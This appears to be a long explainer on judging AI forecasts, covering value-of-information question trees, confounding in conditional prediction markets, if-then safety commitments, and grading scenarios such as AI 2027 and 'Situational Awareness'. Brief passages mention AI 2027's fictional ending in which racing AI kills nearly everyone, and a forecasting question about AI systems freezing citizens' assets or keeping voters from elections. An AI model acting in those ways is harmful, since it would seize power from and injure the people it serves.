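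Researchers from the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change that person's estimate. The result is a tree in which each event leads to a new probability for the final outcome. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how far it would move their own forecast.

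The team ranked the questions by "value of information", which is how much a person expects to learn from the answer. In the solar example, the expected Brier score can serve as a simple measure of uncertainty. Before anyone knows about the subsidies, the analyst's 68% forecast has an expected score of 0.218. Once she knows, the expected score will be 0.16 or 0.24 depending on the branch, or 0.184 on average. Answering the subsidy question therefore removes about 15% of her uncertainty on average. A question about a disaster that has a 1% chance of happening and would cut her forecast to 10% removes less than 2%, because the disaster will probably never happen.

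Among questions resolving by 2030, the ones from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms (p = 0.025). One of the best asked whether, by 2030, AI systems would do something like freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for more than a year, or keeping at least 5% of its adults out of a national election. This question reduced the superforecasters' uncertainty by an average of 3.55%, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question.

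The factor of nine is less impressive than it sounds, because the team chose the platform questions for their popularity, and a question can be popular without helping to predict anything else. The superforecasters also spent no more than a minute on each question. The study measured how much eight people expected to change their minds, which may differ from how much they will change them when the answers arrive. The first real check comes in 2030. For now, the method offers a way to choose what to watch, though even its best early question would remove less than 4% of the uncertainty.

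### Why a conditional price is not a causal effect

McCaslin and colleagues didn't require the events in their trees to cause the outcome. An event could just be a clue to the outcome, as a smoke alarm is to a fire. The difference between a clue and a cause matters when someone uses a conditional forecast to decide what to do.

Prediction markets make conditional forecasts using contracts that pay $1 if B happens but refund traders unless A happens first. If the traders are well informed, a price of 12 cents means that the probability of B given A is about 12%. The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that such prices could guide decisions, an idea he later called futarchy. A company's board could run one market on the share price if it fires the chief executive and another on the share price if it doesn't, then choose the option with the higher price.

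The blogger Dynomight objects in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that these prices show what to expect on learning that A has happened, which can differ from what would happen if someone caused A. For example, people with high levels of vitamin D are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But they are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that taking the vitamin helps only a little, if at all.

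A hypothetical version of the solar example shows how wrong a price can be. In it, legislators keep the subsidies mostly when the solar industry is in trouble.

| State of the industry | Chance of this state | Chance that subsidies continue | Solar wins with subsidies | Solar wins without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 50% | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| Struggling | 50% | 80% | 40% | 30% |

Subsidies raise solar's chances by 10 percentage points whether the industry is healthy or struggling. But if subsidies continue, the industry is probably struggling, so the contract is worth 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 50 cents. If they end, the industry is probably healthy, so the contract is worth 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 70 cents. A legislator who took the difference in price to be the effect of subsidies would conclude that they lower solar's chances by 20 percentage points.

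Statisticians call this confounding. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) makes the same argument with an election. If something, such as who rules North Korea, affects both who wins the US presidency and whether the US suffers a nuclear attack, a market will link the winner to the attack even if the winner has no effect on it.

The problem remains even if the market itself makes the decision, so that legislators' reasons no longer matter. Dynomight's counterexample uses two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The market flips the coin with the higher price and refunds bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice, but traders will pay more for B if they may learn which kind of coin it is before the market closes. If B turns out to be the tails coin, its price collapses and they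 get their money back. A contract on B bought for x then has an expected return of 0.59 × $1 + 0.41 × x, which is more than x at any price below $1.

Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction platform Manifold, set up this market and revealed coin B's nature a day before the market closed. Traders soon bid coin B up to 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, from the platform's newsletter.

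Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that both this market and a variant with a random closing time give badly biased prices. He argues that the bias arises only when new information comes out after traders set a price and before someone decides. It should disappear if the decision immediately follows the price and uses only information the traders have. When the right moment to decide is uncertain, he would hold a new market at each possible moment, with "wait" as one of the options.

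Hanson's other remedies in *Decision Selection Bias* are to let insiders trade and to reject at random about 5% of the proposals the market would have accepted. A random rejection has no hidden reason behind it, so it helps traders price what happens without the change. He acknowledges that prices for what happens *with* the change could still be biased. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that randomising recovers causal estimates only by cutting the link between prices and decisions, and that link was the purpose of the market.

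Manifold's newsletter mostly agrees with the defenders. It calls the coin market artificial because real traders seldom know the exact odds or expect everything to be revealed just before the market closes. It compares the flaw to gerrymandering, a problem that careful design can limit. But it also points out that trades that end in refunds tie up money without earning a return, so someone who expects a refund half the time may do better with a savings account than by correcting a wrong price.

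Hanson's answer is convincing for a board that runs its own market, lets its directors trade and votes at a fixed time, but it doesn't solve the problem for the conditional questions most readers see. When a public platform estimates the chance of some AI disaster "if Congress passes this bill", Congress hasn't agreed to vote according to the forecast, and it may pass the bill because something alarming has already happened. The forecast is then useful for anticipating events, but it is weak evidence about whether the bill is a good idea.

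### A condition added in August 2026

In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project admitted that it had been unclear about what its dates meant. Its supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but the authors had thought little about this, and some had explicitly assumed the opposite. They decided to make all future forecasts conditional on progress going "as fast as is technically feasible", which they considered more informative than guessing the likelihood of various slowdowns.

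One advantage of the change is that the authors are now all answering the same question. Another is that a reader can accept their view of the technology while disagreeing about politics. The change also means that the AI Futures Project doesn't have to predict whether its own campaign will succeed. An unconditional forecast would have required that, because the project had published proposals on 5 August for pacing AI development in the United States.

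Readers can turn a conditional forecast into an ordinary one by estimating how likely the condition is to fail and how likely the event would be if it did. Brendan Halstead, one of the authors, gives an Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 if there is no serious slowdown. Someone who sees a 30% chance of a slowdown, and only a 20% chance of the milestone if one happens, gets 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 48%. One reader of the update asked for a group to publish matching forecasts about governance, which would provide the probability of a slowdown.

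This condition has made the forecasts hard to prove wrong. Nobody has said how to measure "as fast as is technically feasible", and taken strictly, it is never met, because a company could always have spent more or hired faster. If the milestone arrives by 2030, the forecasters will get the credit, since it would presumably have come at least as soon without any slowdown. If it doesn't, they can point to a new law or a delayed data centre and call the forecast void. If only the successes are scored, forecasters do best by always saying 100%. There is no sign that the forecasters intend to use the condition this way, but they could.

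They could fix most of this by listing observable conditions, such as that no major government limits the computing power used to train AI. They could also borrow the climate scientists' method, since their own model takes the growth of computing power as an input and can already simulate policies that restrict it. If they preserved the August version, anyone could later enter the computing power that companies actually had and check whether the model's dates matched events. This would account for a chip shortage or a cap on computing power, but not for a rule about how companies may use AI in their own research.

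### A year or a trigger

A conditional forecast can also become a plan. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes promises to have specific safeguards ready if an AI model gains a specific ability, and to delay the model if they are not. He calls the ability a "tripwire". In his main example, the tripwire is the ability to guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The safeguards are a system that reliably prevents users from getting such help and enough security to stop terrorists from stealing the model.

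People who disagree about when a capability will arrive can still agree on a promise to add safeguards if tests find it. Those who expect the capability soon think the promise will soon lead to real safeguards, while those who expect it late or never think the promise will require little more than testing.

An example with invented figures shows when this is cheaper than picking a year. Running the safeguards costs a company $10 million a year, and testing its models costs $1 million a year. Once the capability exists, each year without the safeguards causes an expected $100 million of harm. The capability will arrive in a whole number of years from 1 to 10, each equally likely.

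A company that plans by the calendar should have the safeguards ready in one year. They then run for an average of 4.5 years before anyone needs them, at a cost of $45 million. Waiting a second year raises the expected cost to $46 million. A company that relies on a trigger pays for an average of 5.5 years of tests, or $5.5 million, and switches the safeguards on when the tests show they are needed. This saves almost $40 million compared with the one-year plan.

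The saving depends on not knowing the date. If everyone knew the capability would arrive in either five or six years, the calendar plan would waste only $5 million on average, slightly less than the cost of the tests.

It also depends on the trigger working. Tests can miss a capability that better prompting would have revealed, and less than five months without safeguards would use up the whole $40 million. The Carnegie Endowment therefore recommends a buffer, with safeguards starting when a model seems close to the tripwire.

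A company can also abandon its promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy set out the safeguards required at each level of capability and included a commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) released a new version in February. According to Firstpost, the new version removed the commitment to pause, and the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The promise had in effect also depended on what competitors and governments did. In the example, a 40% chance that the company drops its promise and leaves the danger uncovered for a year would cancel the trigger's advantage.

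The company can also lose those five months by preparing too slowly. If the safeguards take three years to build and the tests give one year of warning, the company is exposed for two years, at a cost of $200 million. To avoid that, it has to start before the trigger, so it needs to estimate when the trigger will come. Karnofsky expects companies with if-then commitments to draw up plans of the form "We expect AI models with the tripwire capabilities in N years", and he quotes Anthropic as saying that several of its teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have safeguards ready in time.

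The company can also use these figures to choose a deadline for the safeguards. Postponing them by a year saves $10 million if the capability still hasn't arrived and costs $100 million if it has, so they should be ready by the time the chance of arrival reaches 1 in 11, or about 9%. A median date isn't enough to identify that year, because two forecasters could share a median of 2034 while one reaches 9% in 2030 and the other in 2033. If the safeguards take three years to build, the company should start in 2027 if it believes the first forecaster and in 2030 if it believes the second.

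## Year-by-year scenarios such as AI 2027

A probability curve can help a company decide when to start building safeguards, but it doesn't describe the world the company will be working in by then. A scenario is an attempt to describe that world through a story of one possible future, usually with dates, in which each event leads to the next.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company, in *AI 2027*. They wrote it one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it again. In the published version, OpenBrain is close to automating all its coding in early 2027. Its AI then improves itself so quickly that by the end of the year it is far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The story has two endings. In one, the companies race on and AI kills nearly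 everyone in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and switches to a safer design.

A writer who picks the most likely event at every step ends up with a future that is unlikely because it is too calm. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explained this to Filan in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. If a dramatic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the best guess for any given month is that it won't happen, but it has a 67% chance of happening at least once in three years. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably still has too few strange events, although any particular one added to it would almost certainly have been wrong.

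### Why detail makes a story less likely and more convincing

Adding a claim to a story can never make the whole story more likely, because every future in which A and B both happen is also a future in which A happens. People often think the added detail makes the story more likely, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that forecasters gave a higher probability to two events together than to one of them alone. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimates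 (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The second estimate was more than three times the first, although the two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone.

People probably rated the invasion and suspension together as more likely than the suspension alone because the invasion supplies a reason for the suspension. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* rules out the possibility that they took "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion", because each group saw only one of the two statements. Each event in a scenario similarly gives the reader a reason to expect the next. The blogger Scott Alexander, a skilled storyteller, also rewrote the drafts of *AI 2027* to make them more engaging, which made the story more persuasive but no more likely.

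A detailed scenario can be likely to contain an error even when each of its claims is probably true. If a scenario makes ten independent claims and each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With twenty claims, it is about 12%.

Claims in a scenario usually aren't independent, though. If AI improves faster than expected, revenue and spending on data centres will probably grow faster too. If ten claims each have a 90% chance of being true, and are always either all true or all false, then all ten will be true 90% of the time. However strongly the claims are linked, a reader should expect nine of the ten to be true on average, so one false claim is very little evidence about the writer. Finding that most of the claims are true is also little evidence that the ending will happen, because the ending may depend on the one that was false.

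### What the authors think the detail is for

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author and a former OpenAI researcher, accepts that a full story is much less likely to be true than a few specific claims. He considers scenarios a complement to ordinary forecasting.

Writing out a scenario in detail can expose a gap in the reasoning behind it. Lifland and his coauthors tried to write a hopeful ending for *AI 2027* that would still work if making AI safe took longer than two or three months. They couldn't find one with believable international politics, which Lifland regards as a useful result. Their failure is weak evidence that events couldn't go that way, since they may have lacked imagination, but it showed them which part of their hopes they couldn't explain.

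Writing a story can also raise questions that nobody has asked yet. While writing an earlier scenario, Kokotajlo had to decide what chatbots would say when asked whether they had feelings, and he only thought about the issue because the plot had reached that point. Concrete stories also help people find where they disagree. Two people arguing about a "fast takeoff" may mean different things by the term, but each can point to the month in which they stop believing the story.

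These benefits don't depend on the story being accurate. Accuracy does matter for the authors' other argument, which is that concrete predictions let people check years later who was right, and that they themselves can use the results to correct their forecasts.

But detail also makes a scenario hard to revise before it comes out. Moving the takeoff by a year would have meant rewriting much of the text, so the authors made few changes when their views shifted. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the co-authors, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion (the period when AI rapidly improves itself) moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication. The team kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. Other team members' medians ranged from the late 2020s to the early 2030s. The co-author suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile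 fast scenario", which gives events only about a one-in-five chance of moving that fast. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the website saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. A reader who knew only the title could easily have thought they were more confident in 2027 than they were.

### "What 2026 Looks Like" after five years

Kokotajlo wrote the earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Collier (2026) went through it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The table shows separately whether each claim had the right direction and whether it had the right year.

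| Claim | Year in the essay | What happened | Direction | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs cost over $100 million, and revenue can cover them | 2023 | Both happened | Right | Right |
| Hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots | 2026 | Billions do, by Kokotajlo's account | Right | Too late |
| AI gets better answers by running for longer | 2025 | Reasoning models spread from late 2024 | Right | About right |
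| AI agents browse the web and work for long periods | 2025 | Companies released such agents | Right | Right |
| The US and China fight over chips | 2024 | The US imposed sweeping export controls in 2022 | Right | Two years late |
| The chip shortage eases | 2024 | It got worse, and new factories ran late | Wrong | – |
| AI propaganda and censorship split the internet into political camps | 2024–2026 | No such split | Wrong | – |
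| Companies train agents by having them play games such as *Diplomacy* | 2025 | They used coding, mathematics and web research | Wrong | – |

The impressive part of Kokotajlo's forecast is the sequence of AI abilities. He reasoned that a model that predicts text could be trained to chat, that a chatbot could then write notes to itself to reach better answers, and that several such models could check each other's work. His "notes to self" are now usually called chain of thought, and his "bureaucracies" of models are usually called agent frameworks. He says he was somewhat lucky with the exact years.

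The chip prediction got the direction right but not the date. The 30% rule that Fye and colleagues applied to older forecasts would allow a prediction made in 2021 for 2024 to miss by about a year, and this one missed by nearly two. A company that relied on the essay and stocked up on chips by the end of 2023 would have been too late.

The claim about games was wrong in a different way. Agents arrived on time, but Kokotajlo expected developers to build them by training language models on games, merging them with the game-playing AI of the 2010s. An AI called Cicero was already playing *Diplomacy* well in 2022, but companies built their agents differently. Kokotajlo also expected AI assistants to play video games with people in 2026, and admits that he hadn't considered how much it would cost to process the images or how little revenue the feature would bring in.

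Kokotajlo mostly concedes the propaganda claim, but says the effect could be anywhere from negligible to as large as he predicted, because the people running networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. He may be right, but the claim can't count in the essay's favour if he could maintain it whether or not anyone saw the effect. The predicted split into separate internets would have been visible, and it didn't happen.

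Collier suggested that people who expect fast progress in AI underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo disagreed, saying that chip factories were only one case and that he had, if anything, underestimated how quickly people would adopt AI. Eight claims are too few to settle that argument, and Kokotajlo gave no probabilities to score. There is also a selection problem, because people remember this scenario for doing well and nobody has scored all the AI scenarios from 2021.

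The essay's record still deserves some weight, because most of its correct predictions were unusual views at the time and Kokotajlo had committed to them in writing. But he points out that *AI 2027* covers more technological transitions than the essay did, including new kinds of AI architecture and the intelligence explosion, so the essay's good record is only partial evidence that *AI 2027* will be accurate.

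### Grading *AI 2027* by its pace

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates how fast events are moving compared with the scenario, because marking each date right or wrong would discard information about near misses. Its method is to write a detailed trajectory, wait, check whether events are roughly following it, and then stretch or shrink the rest of the timeline to fit.

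pace = time the scenario takes to reach a level ÷ time reality takes

new date = April 2025 + (date in the scenario − April 2025) ÷ pace

OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when AI 2027 came out. In the scenario, a leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion in June 2025, about two months later. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, so its valuation rose at roughly a third of the pace in the scenario.

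In February 2026 the authors estimated that overall progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, coding is about to be automated at the start of 2027, and superintelligence exists by the end of the year. At 65% of that pace, the same period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors also expected computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in future, which shifted their estimate to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

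The 65% figure depends on how the authors averaged the predictions. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions were about computing power, so they averaged within each category before combining the categories, which gave 58–66%. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Their choice is reasonable, since seven similar predictions shouldn't dominate the result. But by the simple formula, full coding automation would arrive in spring 2028 at a pace of 58% and in spring 2027 at a pace of 84%.

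An error in a published graph also made the forecast's accuracy ambiguous. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical trajectory from AI 2027's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faster curve mistakenly shown in the graph. Because readers in 2025 saw that curve, 0.66 is the fairer grade for the forecast as published, while 1.04 is a better test of the reasoning behind it.

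In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to 70–90%. The table gives some of the main results from the two reviews and a revenue comparison from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
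| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Lead of the top US company over its rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Chinese models' lag behind the best US models, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 7 months |
| China brings its AI companies together in a national effort | Mid-2026 | No sign of it |
| Leading company can keep out top criminal hackers | Mid-2026 | Probably not |

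The authors were pleased with their section for early 2026, "Coding Automation", and called the one for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss. Their largest quantitative error was in predicting how important the public would consider AI. The survey they had chosen showed no change, but they believe AI has become much more prominent and wonder whether they chose the wrong measure. That is possible, but they would have had less reason to question the survey if its results had matched their forecast.

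Other forecasters made some of the same mistakes. Respondents to a separate survey expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half, while *AI 2027* was nearly right.

Part of the rise from 65% could come from changes in which predictions the authors counted. In August they dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which would push the average up because progress had been slower than predicted there. But they also dropped the computing predictions for late 2025, which had mostly been on pace. Because the set of predictions changed between the two dates, it is hard to know how much progress had sped up.

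It is easier to score well on the qualitative predictions. The authors judged most of their descriptions of 2025 to be on pace, but one long passage, about how companies train a model to follow written rules, was already true when they published it. They acknowledged that it had been an easy prediction.

The next test comes soon, at the end of 2026, when a typical trajectory as fast as *AI 2027* has an 80% time horizon of about three work weeks. Assuming the recent doubling time, progress is about six months behind that trajectory if the one-week horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra is an 80% horizon, and more than a year behind if it is a 50% horizon.

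### How the authors' own dates moved

The authors kept changing their forecasts after they published the story. The table gives median dates, but the rows aren't exactly comparable because the milestones differ.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
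| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

During 2025 Kokotajlo moved his date later because of improved forecasting models and slightly slower progress than he had expected. In April 2026 he and Lifland moved their dates earlier by about a year and a half. The AI Futures Project cited faster growth in time horizons and the popularity of coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

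In the latest revision, on 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows AI down. At that point a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. This milestone is harder than the Automated Coder, so Lifland now expects progress at least two and a half years sooner than he did in April. He and his colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

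Their largest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. They calculate that this puts AI's effect on research five months ahead of the scenario. But METR's range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. At the low end, the same calculation would give a speedup from AI of about 1.2 instead of 1.7, which would probably be behind the scenario. Naam adds that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence, so outsiders can't easily check the estimate.

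The authors published five days after METR and warned that their modelling might contain errors. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also kept only the simulations from their existing model that matched METR's estimate, and these gave a median of February 2027. But fewer than 4% of the simulations in even Kokotajlo's version had matched it, so the February date comes from a small and unusual group. The date became later when they required those simulations to match an earlier estimate for May too.

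In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He complains that people who changed their minds after METR's report should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing similar progress.

Forecasters should change their minds when they learn something, and publishing each change is more honest than leaving an old date in place. But these dates moved by more than a year in both directions within twelve months, so anyone making a five-year plan should allow for at least that much error in the latest one. The return to 2027 is a new forecast by several of the same people, so it doesn't confirm the original story and could be wrong for the same reasons.

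### What outside graders found

The forecasting company FutureSearch worked with the authors on the original timeline forecast and gave the latest date of the group, 2032. Its *AI 2027 Update* (April 2026) found an "unnerving number of parallels" between the story and events. In the scenario, training an AI to write code also makes it a good hacker. Anthropic reported that improvements in coding and reasoning had also enabled Claude Mythos Preview to find thousands of serious security flaws. The scenario's fictional company, OpenBrain, keeps a dangerous model to itself in January 2027, and Anthropic limited Mythos to about 40 organisations in April 2026.

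Some of the other parallels are looser. In the story, people sympathetic to AI safety lose their positions inside the project, whereas in reality the Pentagon designated a whole company, Anthropic, a supply-chain risk. A reader looking for matches could count that as a hit, but a precise prediction written down in 2025 would probably have been a miss. FutureSearch admits that it cannot measure a story's accuracy, and it noticed that China had played a much smaller part than in the scenario. After all these parallels, it moved its own date by one year, to 2031.

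An independent tracker follows 53 predictions from the scenario. In spring 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. Its maintainer counts the first three groups together, giving 27 of 53, or 51%. Counting only confirmed predictions gives 26%, while leaving out the emerging and untestable ones gives 27 of 31, or 87%. The maintainer also found that most predictions about capabilities were running late, while those about security and government were often early. The tracker uses the scenario authors' own grades as a reference point, so its agreement with them is not fully independent.

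Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate recent forecasts because almost everyone else expected slower progress. His main figure for actual progress, 70–90% of the scenario's pace, comes from its authors, but the revenue comparison doesn't. Even if the scenario ran 25% too fast, it may have been a better guide to 2026 than the many forecasts whose milestones AI reached years early.

Naam reaches the opposite conclusion. At 80% success, the tasks that AI can do in the story are 111 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 114 times as long as those in Google's. At four months per doubling, a factor of 111 would mean a delay of 27 months. The scenario came out less than 27 months ago, so slower progress can't explain the whole gap, and the two measures must differ in other ways too. Naam's figures are therefore a poor test of the predicted time horizons, but they cast doubt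 on whether a long horizon on METR's tasks means that AI can take over research.

### Two years of "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. It called human-level AI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and made many predictions about spending, security and governments. One scorecard, written two years later, judges eight of its claims instead of measuring pace.

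| Verdict | Claims |
|---|---|
| On track | AI outperforms college graduates at knowledge work by 2025–26; computing power and algorithms keep improving at their past rates; spending on AI rises towards a trillion dollars |
| Wrong | Open models fade, leaving the US with a lasting advantage from secret algorithms |
| Open | AI does the work of an AI researcher by 2027; the US government starts its own AI project by 2027 or 2028 |
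| Too early | An intelligence explosion in 2027–29; superintelligence and a decisive military advantage in the 2030s |

The claim about open models failed because the best Chinese ones were only three to six months behind the leading companies' models, at a fraction of the price. One objection is that the most capable models are still secret, and Aschenbrenner may have meant only that. The grader chose the broader reading because the essay's advice about locking down the laboratories depends on it.

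This scorecard improves on the grading of *AI 2027* by stating in advance what would change a verdict. For example, the verdict on the claim about open models would go back to "open" if the gap grew beyond about 18 months for two generations in a row. An audit one year after publication had already found that computing power and algorithms were improving roughly as predicted, although individual models were above or below the trend by up to a factor of about three.

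Even numerical predictions can be hard to grade. The scorecard listed AI revenue as well behind the essay's sketch of about $100 billion a year. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached that level by July 2026, but this matches the sketch only if the figure was for several companies rather than one.

The correct predictions in both works mostly extend existing trends, while predictions about what rivals and governments would do have been less accurate. The most important predictions in both works are for 2027 or later. Their accuracy so far is evidence that the authors understood the trends, but only weak evidence that AI will soon improve itself as fast as they predict.

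### When a missed date counts as partial success

Measuring pace gives a prediction partial credit when it misses its date. In the authors' own calculation, the Automated Coder arrives at the start of 2027. The table shows the pace for several possible arrival dates and whether each meets the 30% rule.

| Automated Coder arrives | Pace | Passes the 30% rule? |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 100% | Yes |
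| July 2027 | 78% | Yes |
| January 2028 | 64% | No |
| January 2030 | 37% | No |
| January 2035 | 18% | No |

The pace never reaches zero, even if the event comes eight years late. A late event passes the 30% rule only if the pace is at least 1 ÷ 1.3, or 77%, whatever the length of the forecast. By that standard, a pace of 65% means a failed date, although "65% of the predicted speed" sounds milder. The August range of 70–90% includes both success and failure.

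Partial credit is fair if the purpose is to update a forecast. If progress is running at 75% of the predicted pace, forecasters can recalculate the later dates. But this method assumes that events will keep following the scenario. *AI 2027* describes mostly steady progress up to 2026, and then AI speeds up its own development. Early measurements could therefore fit the scenario perfectly even if the acceleration never comes. Kokotajlo seems to see the method's limits. Assuming a 75% pace, the method gave mid-2027 for the Automated Coder, but he moved his own August forecast only one month earlier in response.

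The method allows for failure, because its third step is to check whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely". But it has no rule for deciding when they are, and in February the authors guessed that even the end of 2026 would be too soon to be highly confident about whether a takeoff would happen in 2027.

AI 2027 would have looked much less plausible by now if time horizons had stopped growing or AI companies' revenue had stalled in 2025. The scenario also has AI making software progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026, so a careful study in late 2026 that found no speedup would have undermined its central idea. METR found a speedup, though its estimate spans a wide range.

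If 2027 ends without superintelligence, the story in *AI 2027* will be false. That won't refute the idea of an intelligence explosion or the authors' forecasts from April 2025, since most of them expected a later date. A harder test begins when an Automated Coder exists, because in the story superintelligence follows only about a year later. If human researchers are still directing the work three years after that point, the second half of *AI 2027* will have failed, and describing progress as 33% of the predicted pace would hide the failure. The authors could prevent this by stating, before the Automated Coder arrives, the longest delay they would accept.

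## Testing claims about mechanisms

The second half of *AI 2027* depends on the claim that AI able to do AI research will speed up that research. This claim about a mechanism could be true even if every date in the story is wrong, and waiting for the dates to pass is a slow way to test it. If the mechanism is real, it should have other effects, some of which may already be visible.

### What a mechanism claim has to contain

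The claim that "costs tend to fall as production accumulates" is too vague to test properly because it doesn't specify under what conditions production lowers costs, by how much, or what would count as evidence against it. A better version might be that the cost of a factory-made product falls by 10–30% each time cumulative production doubles, provided that raw materials make up little of the cost. If cumulative production of solar panels doubled five times and their cost stayed the same, that would be strong evidence against this version, because even a 10% fall per doubling would have cut the cost by 41%.

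Adding conditions to a claim can explain some exceptions, but it can also protect a false claim. Farmer and Lafond left out crude oil because its cost had not clearly fallen. Oil is a raw material, so it doesn't count against a version of the claim limited to factory-made products. But anyone who adds "factory-made" after looking at oil prices can't use oil to test the new version and needs to test it on products they haven't looked at yet.

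### How much a successful prediction is worth

When a predicted effect appears, a reader should ask how likely it was to appear anyway. The answer determines how far to change one's mind:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the effect if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4, and the claim implies an 80% chance of some effect.

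| Chance of the effect if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief if the effect appears | Belief if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2 | 33% | 8% |
| 5% | 16 | 80% | 5% |

The claim makes the same prediction in both rows. In the first row, the effect is only weak evidence for the claim, because the reader already half expected to see it.

This is why another year of cheaper solar panels does little to support Wright's law, since Moore's law predicts the same thing.

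The chance of the effect if the claim is false is usually harder to estimate than the chance if it is true, and advocates of a mechanism have little reason to work on it. They may also count the same evidence several times. Ten independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, have a combined ratio of about 1,000, but ten reports of one such observation still have a combined ratio of 2.

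### Szilard's chain reaction

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone hoping to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read about the speech in a newspaper and soon thought of a way to do it. If a neutron could break up a nucleus and release two neutrons, those could break up two more nuclei, and the number would double with each round. The eightieth round would break up about 10²⁴ nuclei, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium.

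Szilard applied for a patent on a nuclear chain reaction in 1934 without knowing which element would work or when anyone would find it. His claim required a substance that released more than one usable neutron for each one it absorbed, and enough of it to keep the neutrons from escaping. If no available substance released that many, the reaction would die out. He considered beryllium and later tested indium, but neither could sustain the reaction.

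In December 1938 Szilard wrote to the British Admiralty, which held the patent, that it was no longer worth keeping. That month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that neutrons split uranium. By spring 1939 teams in New York and Paris had found that each split released more than one neutron on average. That result had a high likelihood ratio, because physicists unaware of Szilard's idea had no particular reason to expect it. Enrico Fermi's team started the first controlled chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942.

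A careful reader in 1934 could have accepted Szilard's reasoning and still given a chain reaction a low probability, since nobody knew whether a suitable element existed. If Szilard had forecast a chain reaction by 1938, he would have been wrong, and he was close to giving up when such an element was identified.

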